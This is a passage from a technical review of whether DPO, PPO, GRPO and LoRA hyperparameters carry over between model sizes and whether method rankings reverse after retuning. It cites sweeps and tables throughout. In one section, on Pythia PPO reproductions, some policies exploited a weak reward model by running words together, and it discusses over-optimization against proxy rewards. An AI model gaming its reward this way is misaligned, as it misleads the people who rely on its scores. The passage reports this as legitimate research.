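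The paper presents this as sensitivity to the preference data, but the UltraFeedback runs were also shorter, at about 469 steps compared with 2,031 for Dolci. A shorter run usually needs a higher learning rate to move the model as far.

Run length could explain much of the difference between these learning rates. With AdamW, the learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far a run can move each weight. For the best configurations at 8B, this product is 0.0020 on Dolci (1e-6 × 2,031) and 0.0019 on UltraFeedback (4e-6 × 469). For the Zephyr recipe, which used roughly the same data as the UltraFeedback run, it is about 0.003 (5e-7 × nearly 6,000).

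If the best product of learning rate and run length were the same for both datasets, the best UltraFeedback learning rate would be about 4.3 times the best Dolci rate. Multiplying the best rates from the full Dolci grids by 4.3 gives at least 4.3e-6 for every model up to 8B. These values are all above the UltraFeedback grid, so the highest rate tested would look best, and it did. At 14B the predicted rate is 1.7e-6, which is inside the grid, but 4e-6 did best. Run length could therefore explain the change in the best learning rate at four of the five sizes, although the match doesn't prove that it does.

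Run length doesn't obviously explain why the best beta rose from 0.01 to 0.04 at every size above 0.6B. A shorter run has less time to drift from the reference model, so it should need a lower beta. The datasets may differ in how consistent their preferences are, and Kruzhilov's analysis of noisy judges implies that this can change the best beta. The UltraFeedback runs also used different limits on prompt and answer length.

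Training on only 60,000 Dolci pairs could separate the two explanations, because both runs would then have the same number of steps. Training on UltraFeedback for a little over four epochs would also match the step count, but the result would be harder to interpret because the model would see each pair several times.

In the UltraFeedback result, a change in the data or the number of steps moved the best learning rate at 14B by a factor of at least four, as much as the entire shift with model size among the nine shared configurations. This matters for comparisons across model sizes whichever change was responsible.

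### What nine configurations and one seed can show

A Spearman correlation based on nine configurations is imprecise. If two rankings were unrelated, their correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 and would be above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in twenty. The lowest chat correlation among the larger models (0.48) and the weakest negative one between the groups (−0.13) are well within the range that chance would produce.

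The nine configurations also contain less information than nine unrelated ones would, because they combine only three learning rates with three betas. If the learning rate has the larger effect, each ranking mostly records the order of three rates. The ten pairwise correlations come from only five models, so one odd ranking would affect four of them. The 0.6B ranking is the most doubtful, because a second judge model ranked the chat configurations at that size quite differently.

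The researchers ran only one seed per configuration, so they could not measure how much scores vary between repeated runs. Li's measurements of DPO on school math problems, described earlier, suggest that this variation can be about 2 points at 3B. If it is large compared with the gap between neighboring configurations, the best of the nine could easily be one step away from the true best. One step is a factor of two in learning rate, and the best learning rate falls by only two steps in total among the shared configurations.

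Mahadik and colleagues did check how much the best configuration depends on the choice of tests. They repeatedly drew a set of tests at random from the original eleven, with repeats allowed, and recorded which of the nine configurations came out best. The original best configuration came out best again in 48% to 71% of the draws, depending on model size. That is far more than the 11% expected from a random pick, but a slightly different set of tests would often have produced a different best configuration.

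Repeating every run in the main Qwen3 grids with a second seed would have taken another 6,700 H100-hours. A much smaller experiment could check the most important result, the apparent collapse in the 4B model's performance when the learning rate rises from 2e-6 to 4e-6 at a beta of 0.01. It would repeat the three learning rates at that beta with a few more seeds.

The best-supported conclusion is that borrowing a configuration can greatly reduce performance, since regrets near 1 occurred on several models and on both datasets. The evidence that the best learning rate falls as models get larger is moderate for chat tests on Dolci and weak elsewhere. The study doesn't show how the best beta changes with size, because 0.01 was the lowest value in the grid.

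### Configurations changed rank, but no second method was trained

Mahadik and colleagues trained only with DPO, so their experiments show that the ranking of DPO configurations changes as models grow, but can't show whether the ranking of different methods does. They left other preference losses to future work.

The regrets suggest that DPO settings copied from one model size can be badly wrong at another, which is one condition for a spurious reversal. Predicting which method a fixed recipe would favor also requires knowing whether another method would suffer less from settings copied in the same way, and these results don't show that.

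The study comes closer to showing that DPO can help at one size and hurt at another. At 4B, the configuration borrowed from the smaller models was nearly the worst of the nine shared ones. Some configurations fell below the SFT checkpoint at 4B, but the study doesn't report whether this one did. If it did, an experimenter using it at every size would find that DPO helps at 1.7B and harms at 4B, although half the learning rate would have worked at 4B.

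### Other DPO sweeps across sizes

Few other studies tune DPO separately at several sizes. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, which used HH-RLHF as its preference data, the searches shrank as the models grew, as described earlier. The ranges changed as well:

| Model | Learning rates | Batch sizes | Betas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5e-7, 1e-6, 5e-6, 1e-5 | 32, 64, 128 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
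| Pythia 2.8B | 5e-7, 1e-6, 5e-6, 1e-5 | 32, 64 | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1e-7, 1e-6 | 32, 64 | 0.1 |

The only learning rate common to all three searches is 1e-6. It was the highest rate searched for the 7B model and the second lowest for the smaller models. Even if the selected rates fell with size, the search ranges alone could have caused this. The configurations that Mahadik and colleagues added at particular sizes have the same weakness, so the nine shared ones are the better test of the trend.

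The 7B search was small because one DPO run on Llama 2 took about 49 GPU-hours for a single epoch, so running all 48 of GPT-2's configurations would have taken about 2,350 GPU-hours. Training for only one epoch was probably less of a handicap than it seems, since most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss by the end of the first epoch. The researchers chose settings using one seed and reused them for the other seeds of the same model. This was reasonable for their purpose of studying how DPO changes a model's ranking of answers.

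Other researchers consider similar size enough reason to share settings. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), Viano, Zhou and colleagues propose variants of DPO that also use how much better the preferred answer is. Each variant adds a setting that controls how much the algorithm relies on the ratings. They tried five values of each new setting on Zephyr-7B and reused the best for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which they describe as "of similar size".

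Results from Qwen3 and Llama suggest that similar size alone is a weak reason to reuse settings, because the same learning rates and betas ranked in roughly opposite orders on the two 8B models. The new settings may transfer better than learning rate and beta because they represent how accurate the ratings are, which depends mainly on the dataset. Reusing them on Mistral-7B is only a mild test, though, since Zephyr-7B was built from it. Viano and colleagues compared only 7B and 8B models, so their experiments can't show whether a value chosen at 7B would work at 70B.

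Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the sweep with the clearest results on beta and size, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of beta and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC (which drops to zero once the preferred summary's margin over the rejected one is large enough). GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

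For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. The researchers call the decline over-optimization. They fitted the win rate with

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. Beyond that distance, further training makes the summaries worse. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support the hump more strongly than the exact formula.

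At the same betas, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models, scored lower and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO. The same beta therefore allows a different amount of movement at each size. Someone who used a beta that suited the 6.9B model could push the 1B model past its peak score and conclude that preference optimization only works on larger models.

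Part of the explanation may be that small models learn cruder patterns from the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted much more of the change in its probability after DPO for the 1B model than for the larger ones. Longer answers are often preferred in such datasets, so a model that mostly learns to favor length will soon stop improving.

These results seem to conflict with the Qwen3 study. The Pythia sweep suggests that small models need more restraint, while the smallest Qwen3 models did best at high learning rates with the lowest beta, which restrains them least. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so either pattern could be specific to its setting. The Pythia sweep also compared betas rather than learning rates. If the learning rate was too high for the 1B model, it would have moved the model further from the reference at every beta,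 and a lower rate might have removed part of the difference between sizes.

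## Do reinforcement learning settings carry over between sizes?

RL adds settings that DPO lacks, and in theory some of them should depend on model size. OpenAI's early recipes used lower learning rates for larger models but the same KL coefficient for all. A later reproduction used one learning rate for models of 1B to 6.9B parameters. Its scores still rose with size, but two of its four runs at 1B failed. In a newer study of reasoning models, the best limit on the size of each update differed between the 4B and 8B models.

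### How PPO and GRPO update a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In each round of RL, it writes answers to a batch of prompts and gets a grade for each. PPO compares each grade with a prediction from a second network, the value function. The difference is the advantage, A, which is positive when an answer did better than expected. For each token in the answer, PPO then maximizes

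min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε, the clip range, is usually 0.2. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the answer turned out well. PPO gains by raising that probability to 0.12 but gains nothing by going further. The next round starts from the new probability, so the policy can still move a long way over many rounds.

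The effect of the clip range depends on the learning rate. At the first optimizer step of a round, the probability ratio r is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. Clipping matters only if later steps in the round push r outside the clip range for some tokens, which may hardly ever happen at a low learning rate.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, does without the value function. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the advantage of an answer is

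A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward. DAPO, a later variant, has no KL penalty and sets separate upper and lower clip limits.

The table shows GRPO's advantages with eight answers per prompt, when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
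|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If a prompt's eight answers are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The effect of the number of samples per prompt should therefore depend on model size. In a batch of 128 prompts with eight answers each, a small model that solves each problem half the time will give a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 127 prompts. A larger model that solves each problem 95% of the time will do so on only about 43. The larger model learns from about a third as many prompts per round, so its updates are noisier, and a learning rate tuned on the small model may be too high for it. This is an inference from the formula, and it assumes that all the problems are equally hard.

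Dividing by the standard deviation can also destabilize training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models on easy and hard mathematics problems, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. On the easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly identical, so the divisor shrank and the updates became too large. Training was more stable without the division. On the hard problems, the division made little difference. Problems that are hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, so the same normalization rule could work at one size and destabilize training at another. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment changed the problems and not the model size.

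### The settings OpenAI chose at each size

Two OpenAI papers give settings for several model sizes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of models that follow general instructions.

| | Summaries, 1.3B | Summaries, 6.7B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 6B | InstructGPT, 175B |
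|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT rate for the model that starts RL | 6.35e-5 | 2.83e-5 | 5e-6 | 1.04e-5 | 2.45e-6 |
| PPO learning rate | 1.5e-5 | 7e-6 | searched 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 | searched 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 | tried 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6 |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Answers per batch | 512 | 256 | 512 | 512 | 512 |

For summarization, the PPO learning rate fell by a factor of 2.1 between the 1.3B and 6.7B models while the width doubled, which is close to what the 1/n argument for hidden layers predicts. But Stiennon and colleagues chose these rates after a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation from model size, and they also halved the batch size for the larger model. Each model trained on a million summaries, or about 1,950 batches at 1.3B and 3,900 at 6.7B. The learning rate times the number of batches is therefore similar for both, at 0.029 for the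 small model and 0.027 for the large one. If both models take the same number of steps per batch, the lower rate may only have offset the extra updates, as in the comparison of Dolci and UltraFeedback runs.

The SFT learning rates from the same project are better evidence, because they came from sweeps of at least seven values at a constant batch size. The chosen rate fell from 6.35e-5 at 1.3B to 5.66e-5 at 3B, then to 2.83e-5 at both 6.7B and 13B. Over that range, model width grows by a factor of 2.5 and the learning rate falls by a factor of 2.2, which gives an exponent of about 0.88. That is close to Tinker's exponent of 0.781 for Llama and far from its 0.0775 for Qwen.

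In InstructGPT, the learning rate chosen for the SFT models that initialized RL doubled between 1.3B and 6B, then fell by more than a factor of four at 175B. The batch for the 175B model was a quarter as large, which would account for a factor of two of that drop under the square-root rule. The researchers compared five rates at each of the two smaller sizes and three at 175B.

The InstructGPT paper describes a scan of learning rates at 1.3B and 6B for plain PPO and for PPO-ptx, which mixes in gradients from pretraining text to preserve abilities that RL would otherwise erode. Every plain PPO run with a rate above 8.05e-6 diverged. The rates that the paper names fit a grid in which each value is about 1.5 times the one before, so the rate above which training diverges could differ between the two sizes by up to that factor without the scan showing it.

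The highest stable learning rate also depends on the task and the rest of the training setup. Stiennon and colleagues trained their 1.3B summarization model at a learning rate of 1.5e-5, nearly twice the highest rate at which plain PPO stayed stable for InstructGPT.

PPO-ptx appeared less sensitive to the learning rate than plain PPO, and such a difference in sensitivity is one of the conditions for a false ranking. Plain PPO would have diverged at 1.5e-5, the rate used in the summarization project. If PPO-ptx had not diverged at that rate, the pretraining text would have appeared to help much more than it does when both methods use a suitable rate.

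At 175B, the researchers had the resources to test only two learning rates, both near the bottom of the range they had searched on the smaller models. If a rate of 8e-6 had been best at 175B, this search would not have found it. They selected the final models at every size by human ratings.

Several other InstructGPT settings came from experiments on the 1.3B model. The researchers tried batches of 64 to 1,024 answers there, found 512 best, and used it at every size up to 175B, a model more than 100 times as large. The weight on the pretraining gradients has somewhat better support, because the researchers tested a range of values and reported that 27.8 seemed to work well from 1.3B to 175B.

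The InstructGPT paper also varied the KL coefficient. Human ratings were poor at 0 and at 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02, so it used 0.02 throughout. On the 1.3B model, RL still lowered scores on public language tests with a coefficient of 2, even though the reward fell sharply. These results show that the coefficient matters and give one good value for it, but they don't show that the best value is the same at 1.3B and 175B.

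### One learning rate for three sizes

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarization project on Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B. They used a learning rate of 3e-6 for SFT, reward models and PPO at every size, without a sweep, whereas OpenAI had run separate sweeps. The KL coefficient was 0.05, the clip range 0.2 and the batch size 512, and each run covered about a million answers. They repeated everything with four seeds and used GPT-3.5 to compare the policies' summaries with summaries written by people.

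The win rate still grew with size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the 2.8B and 6.9B models did better than OpenAI's released 1.3B model. So a single learning rate was enough to reproduce the trend that OpenAI had found with rates chosen by size. That rate was cautious, five times lower than OpenAI's PPO rate at 1.3B and 2.3 times lower at 6.7B. Without a sweep, we can't tell how much better any of the three sizes would have done at its own best rate.

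The fixed recipe failed in two runs at 1B. The KL divergence from the reference model reached about 50 in one and 85 in the other, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together without spaces. Both runs still earned a higher total reward than the others after the KL penalty, which at a coefficient of 0.05 was about 2.5 points in one and 4.25 in the other. The 1B reward model's scores on held-out preference data had a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a gain of 1.5 to 2.6 standard deviations was enough to offset the penalty.

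A study with one seed per size could easily have drawn one of these runs and reported a reversal of the second form, with PPO helping at 2.8B and wrecking the model at 1B.

The learning rate may not be the main cause of the failures, because the 1B reward model was also much worse than the larger ones. Huang and colleagues measured how often each reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 about which of two summaries was better. Agreement was 0.77 at 6.9B and 0.73 at 2.8B, but only about 0.4 at 1B, which is worse than guessing. A policy that maximizes scores from a reward model this poor can do badly at any learning rate.

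The effective strength of the same KL coefficient also differed between sizes, because the penalty is in units of reward and the spread of the reward models' scores varied.

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of reward | 1.66 | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| KL divergence that one standard deviation of reward pays for | 33 | 27 | 38 |

(The second row divides the first by 0.05.) Relative to the spread of the reward model's scores, the restraint was about 30% weaker at 6.9B than at 2.8B, even though the setting was the same. The spread doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, so no simple rule for scaling the coefficient with model size would correct this. Rescaling each reward model's scores to the same standard deviation before RL would remove this particular difference.

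### The KL penalty and policy size

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6B "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then trained policies to maximize the proxy score while tracking the gold score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score mostly kept rising. The curve they fitted for RL has the same form as the one Rafailov and colleagues later used for DPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes this as the closest earlier experiment to its own and notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data.

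Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same proxy reward model, with the KL penalty set to zero. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from RL. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The results were similar with a much larger proxy.

The best KL distance at which to stop training seems to carry over between model sizes, but the best number of steps may not, because the 6B policy had moved less far than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If a larger policy had half the KL of a smaller one at each step, it would need about 1.4 times as many steps to reach the KL where performance peaks. Using the smaller policy's best number of steps for both would therefore stop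 the larger one too early, while using the larger policy's number would train the smaller one past its peak.

Small policies also drifted further under shared settings in two sets of Pythia experiments, Huang and colleagues' PPO runs and the DPO sweep. In the PPO runs, however, smaller policies had smaller reward models. Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models allow more over-optimization, which could explain part of the failure at 1B. The InstructGPT experiments avoided this problem by using one 6B reward model for every policy size.

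Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the coefficient. The penalty made the policy settle sooner and at a smaller distance, an effect they compared to early stopping. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, so they set the coefficient to zero in their other experiments.

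If this held at every size, a KL coefficient copied from a small model would do little lasting damage. Too low a coefficient would push the policy past its peak, but the experimenter could recover the best result by keeping an earlier checkpoint. Too high a coefficient would stop the policy short of its peak, and more steps might not fix that.

That conclusion is fragile. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty at only one policy size, mostly used default PPO settings, and warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It also seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where a coefficient of zero gave poor human ratings. The two results are compatible if the InstructGPT runs, which had a fixed length, continued past their peak without a penalty. Gao and colleagues could measure the gold score throughout training, while the InstructGPT team had to pay people to rate each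 model.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL to compare different methods. Best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, reaches its peak gold score at a much smaller KL than RL does. Stopping both methods at the same KL would therefore favor whichever one peaks near that KL.

### The best clip range at 4B and 8B

PPO's usual clip range of 0.2 limits how much each update can raise the probability of an unlikely token. Over many rounds, the policy may start writing nearly the same answer every time and stop exploring. Raising only the upper limit lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more per update. DAPO set it to 0.28, and many later projects copied that value.

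Liu and colleagues tested upper clip limits from 0.20 to 0.32 on post-trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained on 5,000 mathematics problems of medium difficulty and evaluated on six sets of harder and easier problems. At 4B, accuracy improved gradually as the limit rose, and 0.32 did best. At 8B, accuracy did not improve steadily, and 0.28 did best. They concluded that performance follows a kind of scaling law in the clip limit on the smaller model but not on the larger one.

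The evidence for a size effect is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The best value at 4B was the largest one tested, so the true best may be higher. The larger model also has only twice as many parameters as the smaller one. The shaded bands on the accuracy curves show how much scores fluctuate between steps, not how much they vary across seeds. The differences at stake are also small, since the post-trained models gained only about 2% from RL in the study's baseline runs.

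The starting checkpoint changed the effect of the clip limit more clearly than size did. On base models, a higher limit made little difference or reduced accuracy. The old and new policies differed so little that only about 0.3% of tokens reached the limit. On the post-trained versions, a higher limit kept the answers more varied and improved accuracy. At 8B, averaging the loss over all tokens worked better on the base model, while averaging within each answer first worked better on the post-trained one in most settings. Comparing a base model at one size with a post-trained model at another could make these differences look like an effect of size.

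Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-6 and a batch of 1,024 answers (eight for each of 128 prompts) at both sizes. They didn't test whether either setting carries over. Since the clip limit matters only when updates are large enough to reach it, the best limit could also change with the learning rate. For example, if 1e-6 was lower relative to the 4B model's best learning rate than to the 8B model's, the two models would have responded differently to the limit. Searching for the best learning rate separately for each model would remove that cause.

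Their study therefore includes no GRPO equivalent of InstructGPT's scan of learning rates at 1.3B and 6B. Such a sweep would need to vary the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the number of samples per prompt at each size, because a larger model that solves more of the problems changes how many prompts provide any training signal.

### Epochs and pretraining

In RL, the policy generates new answers to the prompts in every epoch. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, varied the number of epochs from 0 to 32 on a 1B model they had pretrained. They used PPO with 100,000 mathematics problems and a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs, but the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct fell sharply after 4, so the best number of epochs depended on which measure was used to choose it. The longer runs made the model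 more consistent on problems it could already solve without increasing the number it could solve.

Qi and colleagues also ran RL on 1B and 4B models after different amounts of pretraining. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems when the model writes one answer without random sampling.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
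| 4B | 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| 1B | 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
| 4B | 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 | 5.8 |

The smaller model gained more from RL after 80 billion tokens of pretraining and the larger one gained more after 160 billion, but the differences in gain are only 1.5 and 1.1 points, which could be chance. The change in the SFT scores is much larger, and it shows that a 4B model with too little pretraining can perform like a 1B model. So even at the same learning rate, clip range and KL coefficient, a comparison of two model sizes may really be a comparison of two amounts of pretraining. Pretraining data also affected whether RL helped. RL consistently raised the scores of a 1B model that had extra pretraining on mathematical text, but without that pretraining it lowered some scores below those of the SFT model.

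## Which method rankings changed after retuning?

Equal tuning has shrunk, erased or flipped the leads of several published post-training methods, almost always in comparisons at a single model size. None of the comparisons below shows a published ranking reversal between model sizes that disappeared after retuning. In the closest case, the researchers corrected the learning rate themselves.

### LoRA variants against plain LoRA

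Papers that propose variants of LoRA often report large gains. PiSSA starts the two added matrices from the main components of the original weights, and its paper reported about 10% better accuracy with Llama on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and its paper reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions. LoFT makes LoRA's optimizer steps resemble those of full fine-tuning, and its paper reported a further 40% gain over DoRA.

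Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants. Of these, 46 gave results at a fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then tuned each method themselves, trying up to 16 learning rates, each about 1.8 times the one before. The table shows the gap between the best and worst methods at rank 128 after tuning. The Qwen3 comparison covers plain LoRA and nine variants, and the others cover plain LoRA and four variants.

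| Model | Task | Gap between best and worst method, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Math | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Math | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | Math | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | Code | 1.75 |
| Llama 2 13B | Math | 1.81 |

On the 1B model, the best scores typically varied by 0.3 to 0.8 points between repeated runs, so a gap of 0.52 could easily be noise.

In the full results for that model, which method scores highest depends on the fixed learning rate. The scores are accuracies on math problems with a batch size of 64.

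| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 2e-4 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 6.3e-4 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 1.1e-3 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| 3.6e-3 | 1.5 | 5.8 |

At a learning rate of 2e-5, PiSSA scores 50% higher than LoRA, but at 1.1e-3 LoRA leads by more than 4 points. PiSSA leads again at 3.6e-3, but only because LoRA's score has collapsed further than PiSSA's. When each method uses its own best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points.

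The methods' best learning rates differ because their initializations differ. In the standard theory, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in its most curved direction, and large steps overshoot where the curvature is high. On Qwen3, Lee and colleagues measured a curvature about ten times higher for PiSSA than for LoRA at the start of training, and PiSSA's best rate was ten times lower. The match is looser for OLoRA and LoRA-GA, whose curvature was up to 100 times higher than LoRA's but whose best rates were only 18 times lower.

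PiSSA needed a lower learning rate than LoRA on every model and task in the study. A shared low rate would therefore tend to favor PiSSA at every size, giving a consistent but wrong ranking. A shared rate near the point where the two methods' performance curves cross is riskier because a small shift in that point with model size would reverse the ranking.

The order of PiSSA and LoRA also depended on the adapter rank. On Gemma 3 1B, tuned PiSSA trailed tuned LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, but led by 0.22 at rank 128 and 0.33 at rank 256. If a study used higher ranks for larger models, PiSSA could appear to overtake LoRA because of model size when the change in rank was responsible.

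Some methods may keep their lead after tuning. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One, a variant they didn't test, whose paper reported a lead of about 2% on Llama after a thorough search over learning rates. They also kept the learning-rate schedule and adapter placement fixed, and tested no models above 13B.

### One-stage and two-stage preference methods

ORPO and ASFT, unlike DPO, combine SFT and preference training in a single stage, with no reference model and no beta. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether this design helps. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback both with the original methods and with versions that do SFT first and then use only the preference part of the loss. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical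 problems.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO, one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO after SFT | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| ASFT, one stage | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| ASFT after SFT | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| DPO after SFT | 23.4 | 17.5 |

One-stage ORPO trailed DPO by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Two-stage ORPO matched DPO on that benchmark but still trailed it by about 2 points on Arena-Hard.

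Some of the gain from the second stage may come from an incomplete search of the one-stage settings. For one-stage training, the researchers tried learning rates of 6e-6, 8e-6 and 1e-5, and four weights for the preference loss, up to 1. ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and the highest weight, so a wider search might have raised its score.

The researchers then added a beta to the ORPO and ASFT losses. The original losses correspond to a beta of 1, so using them as published in effect fixes a setting that is tuned for the competing methods. For these runs, the researchers did SFT on UltraChat, a separate set of conversations, which raised all the scores. Tuning beta on the 8B model improved ORPO by 3.46 points on AlpacaEval 2 and ASFT by 8.27. ORPO's tuned score was 28.25, which implies about 24.8 at a beta of 1. Tuned DPO scored 26.82, so ORPO went from about 2 points behind DPO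 to 1.4 points ahead.

ASFT changed most on a summarization task with a 3B Llama model. GPT-4o preferred ASFT's summaries to the reference summaries 87.2% of the time at the best beta, 0.001, compared with 91.2% for tuned DPO. At a beta of 1, as in the published loss, ASFT would have won only about 44% of comparisons, 43.4 points less. Researchers who used that loss would have concluded that ASFT summarizes very poorly.

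### Do the tuned rankings change with size?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods separately on a 3B and an 8B Llama model, trying at least six betas for each method and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. Their study is one of the few that comes near a tuned comparison across sizes. The first four methods in the table are pairwise, so their loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The last four are pointwise and push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately.

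| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.43 | 26.82 |
| IPO | 11.24 | 28.18 |
| SimPO | 10.56 | 27.65 |
| ORPO | 10.67 | 28.25 |
| APO-Zero | 10.36 | 23.15 |
| NCA | 10.33 | 23.21 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.62 | 23.19 |
| ASFT | 10.63 | 20.82 |

The pairwise methods' average lead over the pointwise methods grows from 0.49 points at 3B to 5.13 at 8B. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, the split into pairwise and pointwise gives the largest gap at 8B, which would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time.

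The researchers attribute the pairwise lead to pointwise losses wasting some of the model's capacity. A model may give all answers to one prompt high scores and all answers to another low ones. Pairwise losses ignore such shifts because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but pointwise losses push the model to remove them. When a task is very hard for the model, neither method learns much, and when it is very easy, the model has capacity to spare, so the gap should appear only at intermediate difficulty. In a toy experiment with tiny networks, pairwise and pointwise losses did about equally well with one hidden unit, pairwise losses did better with three, and the gap disappeared above four. If this explanation is right, the pairwise lead is a real effect of size and should shrink again on larger models.

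The hyperparameter search could still account for part of the widening. At 8B, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at 3e-7, the lowest learning rate tested, so a lower rate might have narrowed the gap. A later experiment on math problems with Qwen 2.5 has the same weakness. The pairwise lead in that experiment, averaged over the same eight methods and several math tests, grew from 0.8 points at 7B to 1.5 at 14B. But on the 14B model, seven of the eight methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested.

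In the table, DPO leads ORPO on AlpacaEval by 0.76 points at 3B but trails by 1.43 at 8B. MT-Bench shows the same pattern, with DPO scoring 3.81 to ORPO's 3.67 at 3B and 5.31 to 5.52 at 8B. The study tuned both methods, but this is weak evidence of a real reversal because each AlpacaEval gap is only about as large as its standard error. The search may also have missed DPO's best learning rate. At both sizes, DPO did best at 1e-6, the highest rate tested, and its scores fell steadily at lower rates.

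Other studies suggest DPO might have done better at a higher learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues found 4e-6 best for an 8B Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, with the same batch size and a single epoch, and that was the highest rate in their grid. If the same holds for Llama, the search at 8B stopped too low for DPO. ORPO's best rate at both sizes was 5e-7, inside its search range. The swap could therefore be a false reversal, caused by a search range that left out DPO's best rate.

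Using the same hyperparameters at 3B and 8B might have done little harm. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against the learning rate divided by beta, and each method's curves at the two sizes had similar shapes and were only slightly shifted. The best DPO ratio rose about threefold from 3B to 8B, while at 3B the best ratios for summarization and general instructions differed sevenfold.

### DPO against its variants

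DPO loss can fall even when both the preferred and rejected answers become less likely, provided that the rejected one's probability falls further. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, add a penalty called budget-controlled regularization (BCR), which starts only when the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by more than a set budget.

They argue that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak baselines. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because they don't compare any earlier baseline before and after tuning. They tuned the standard methods at eight learning rates from 1e-6 to 8e-6, and BCR added little to those baselines. The table shows each win rate without and then with BCR.

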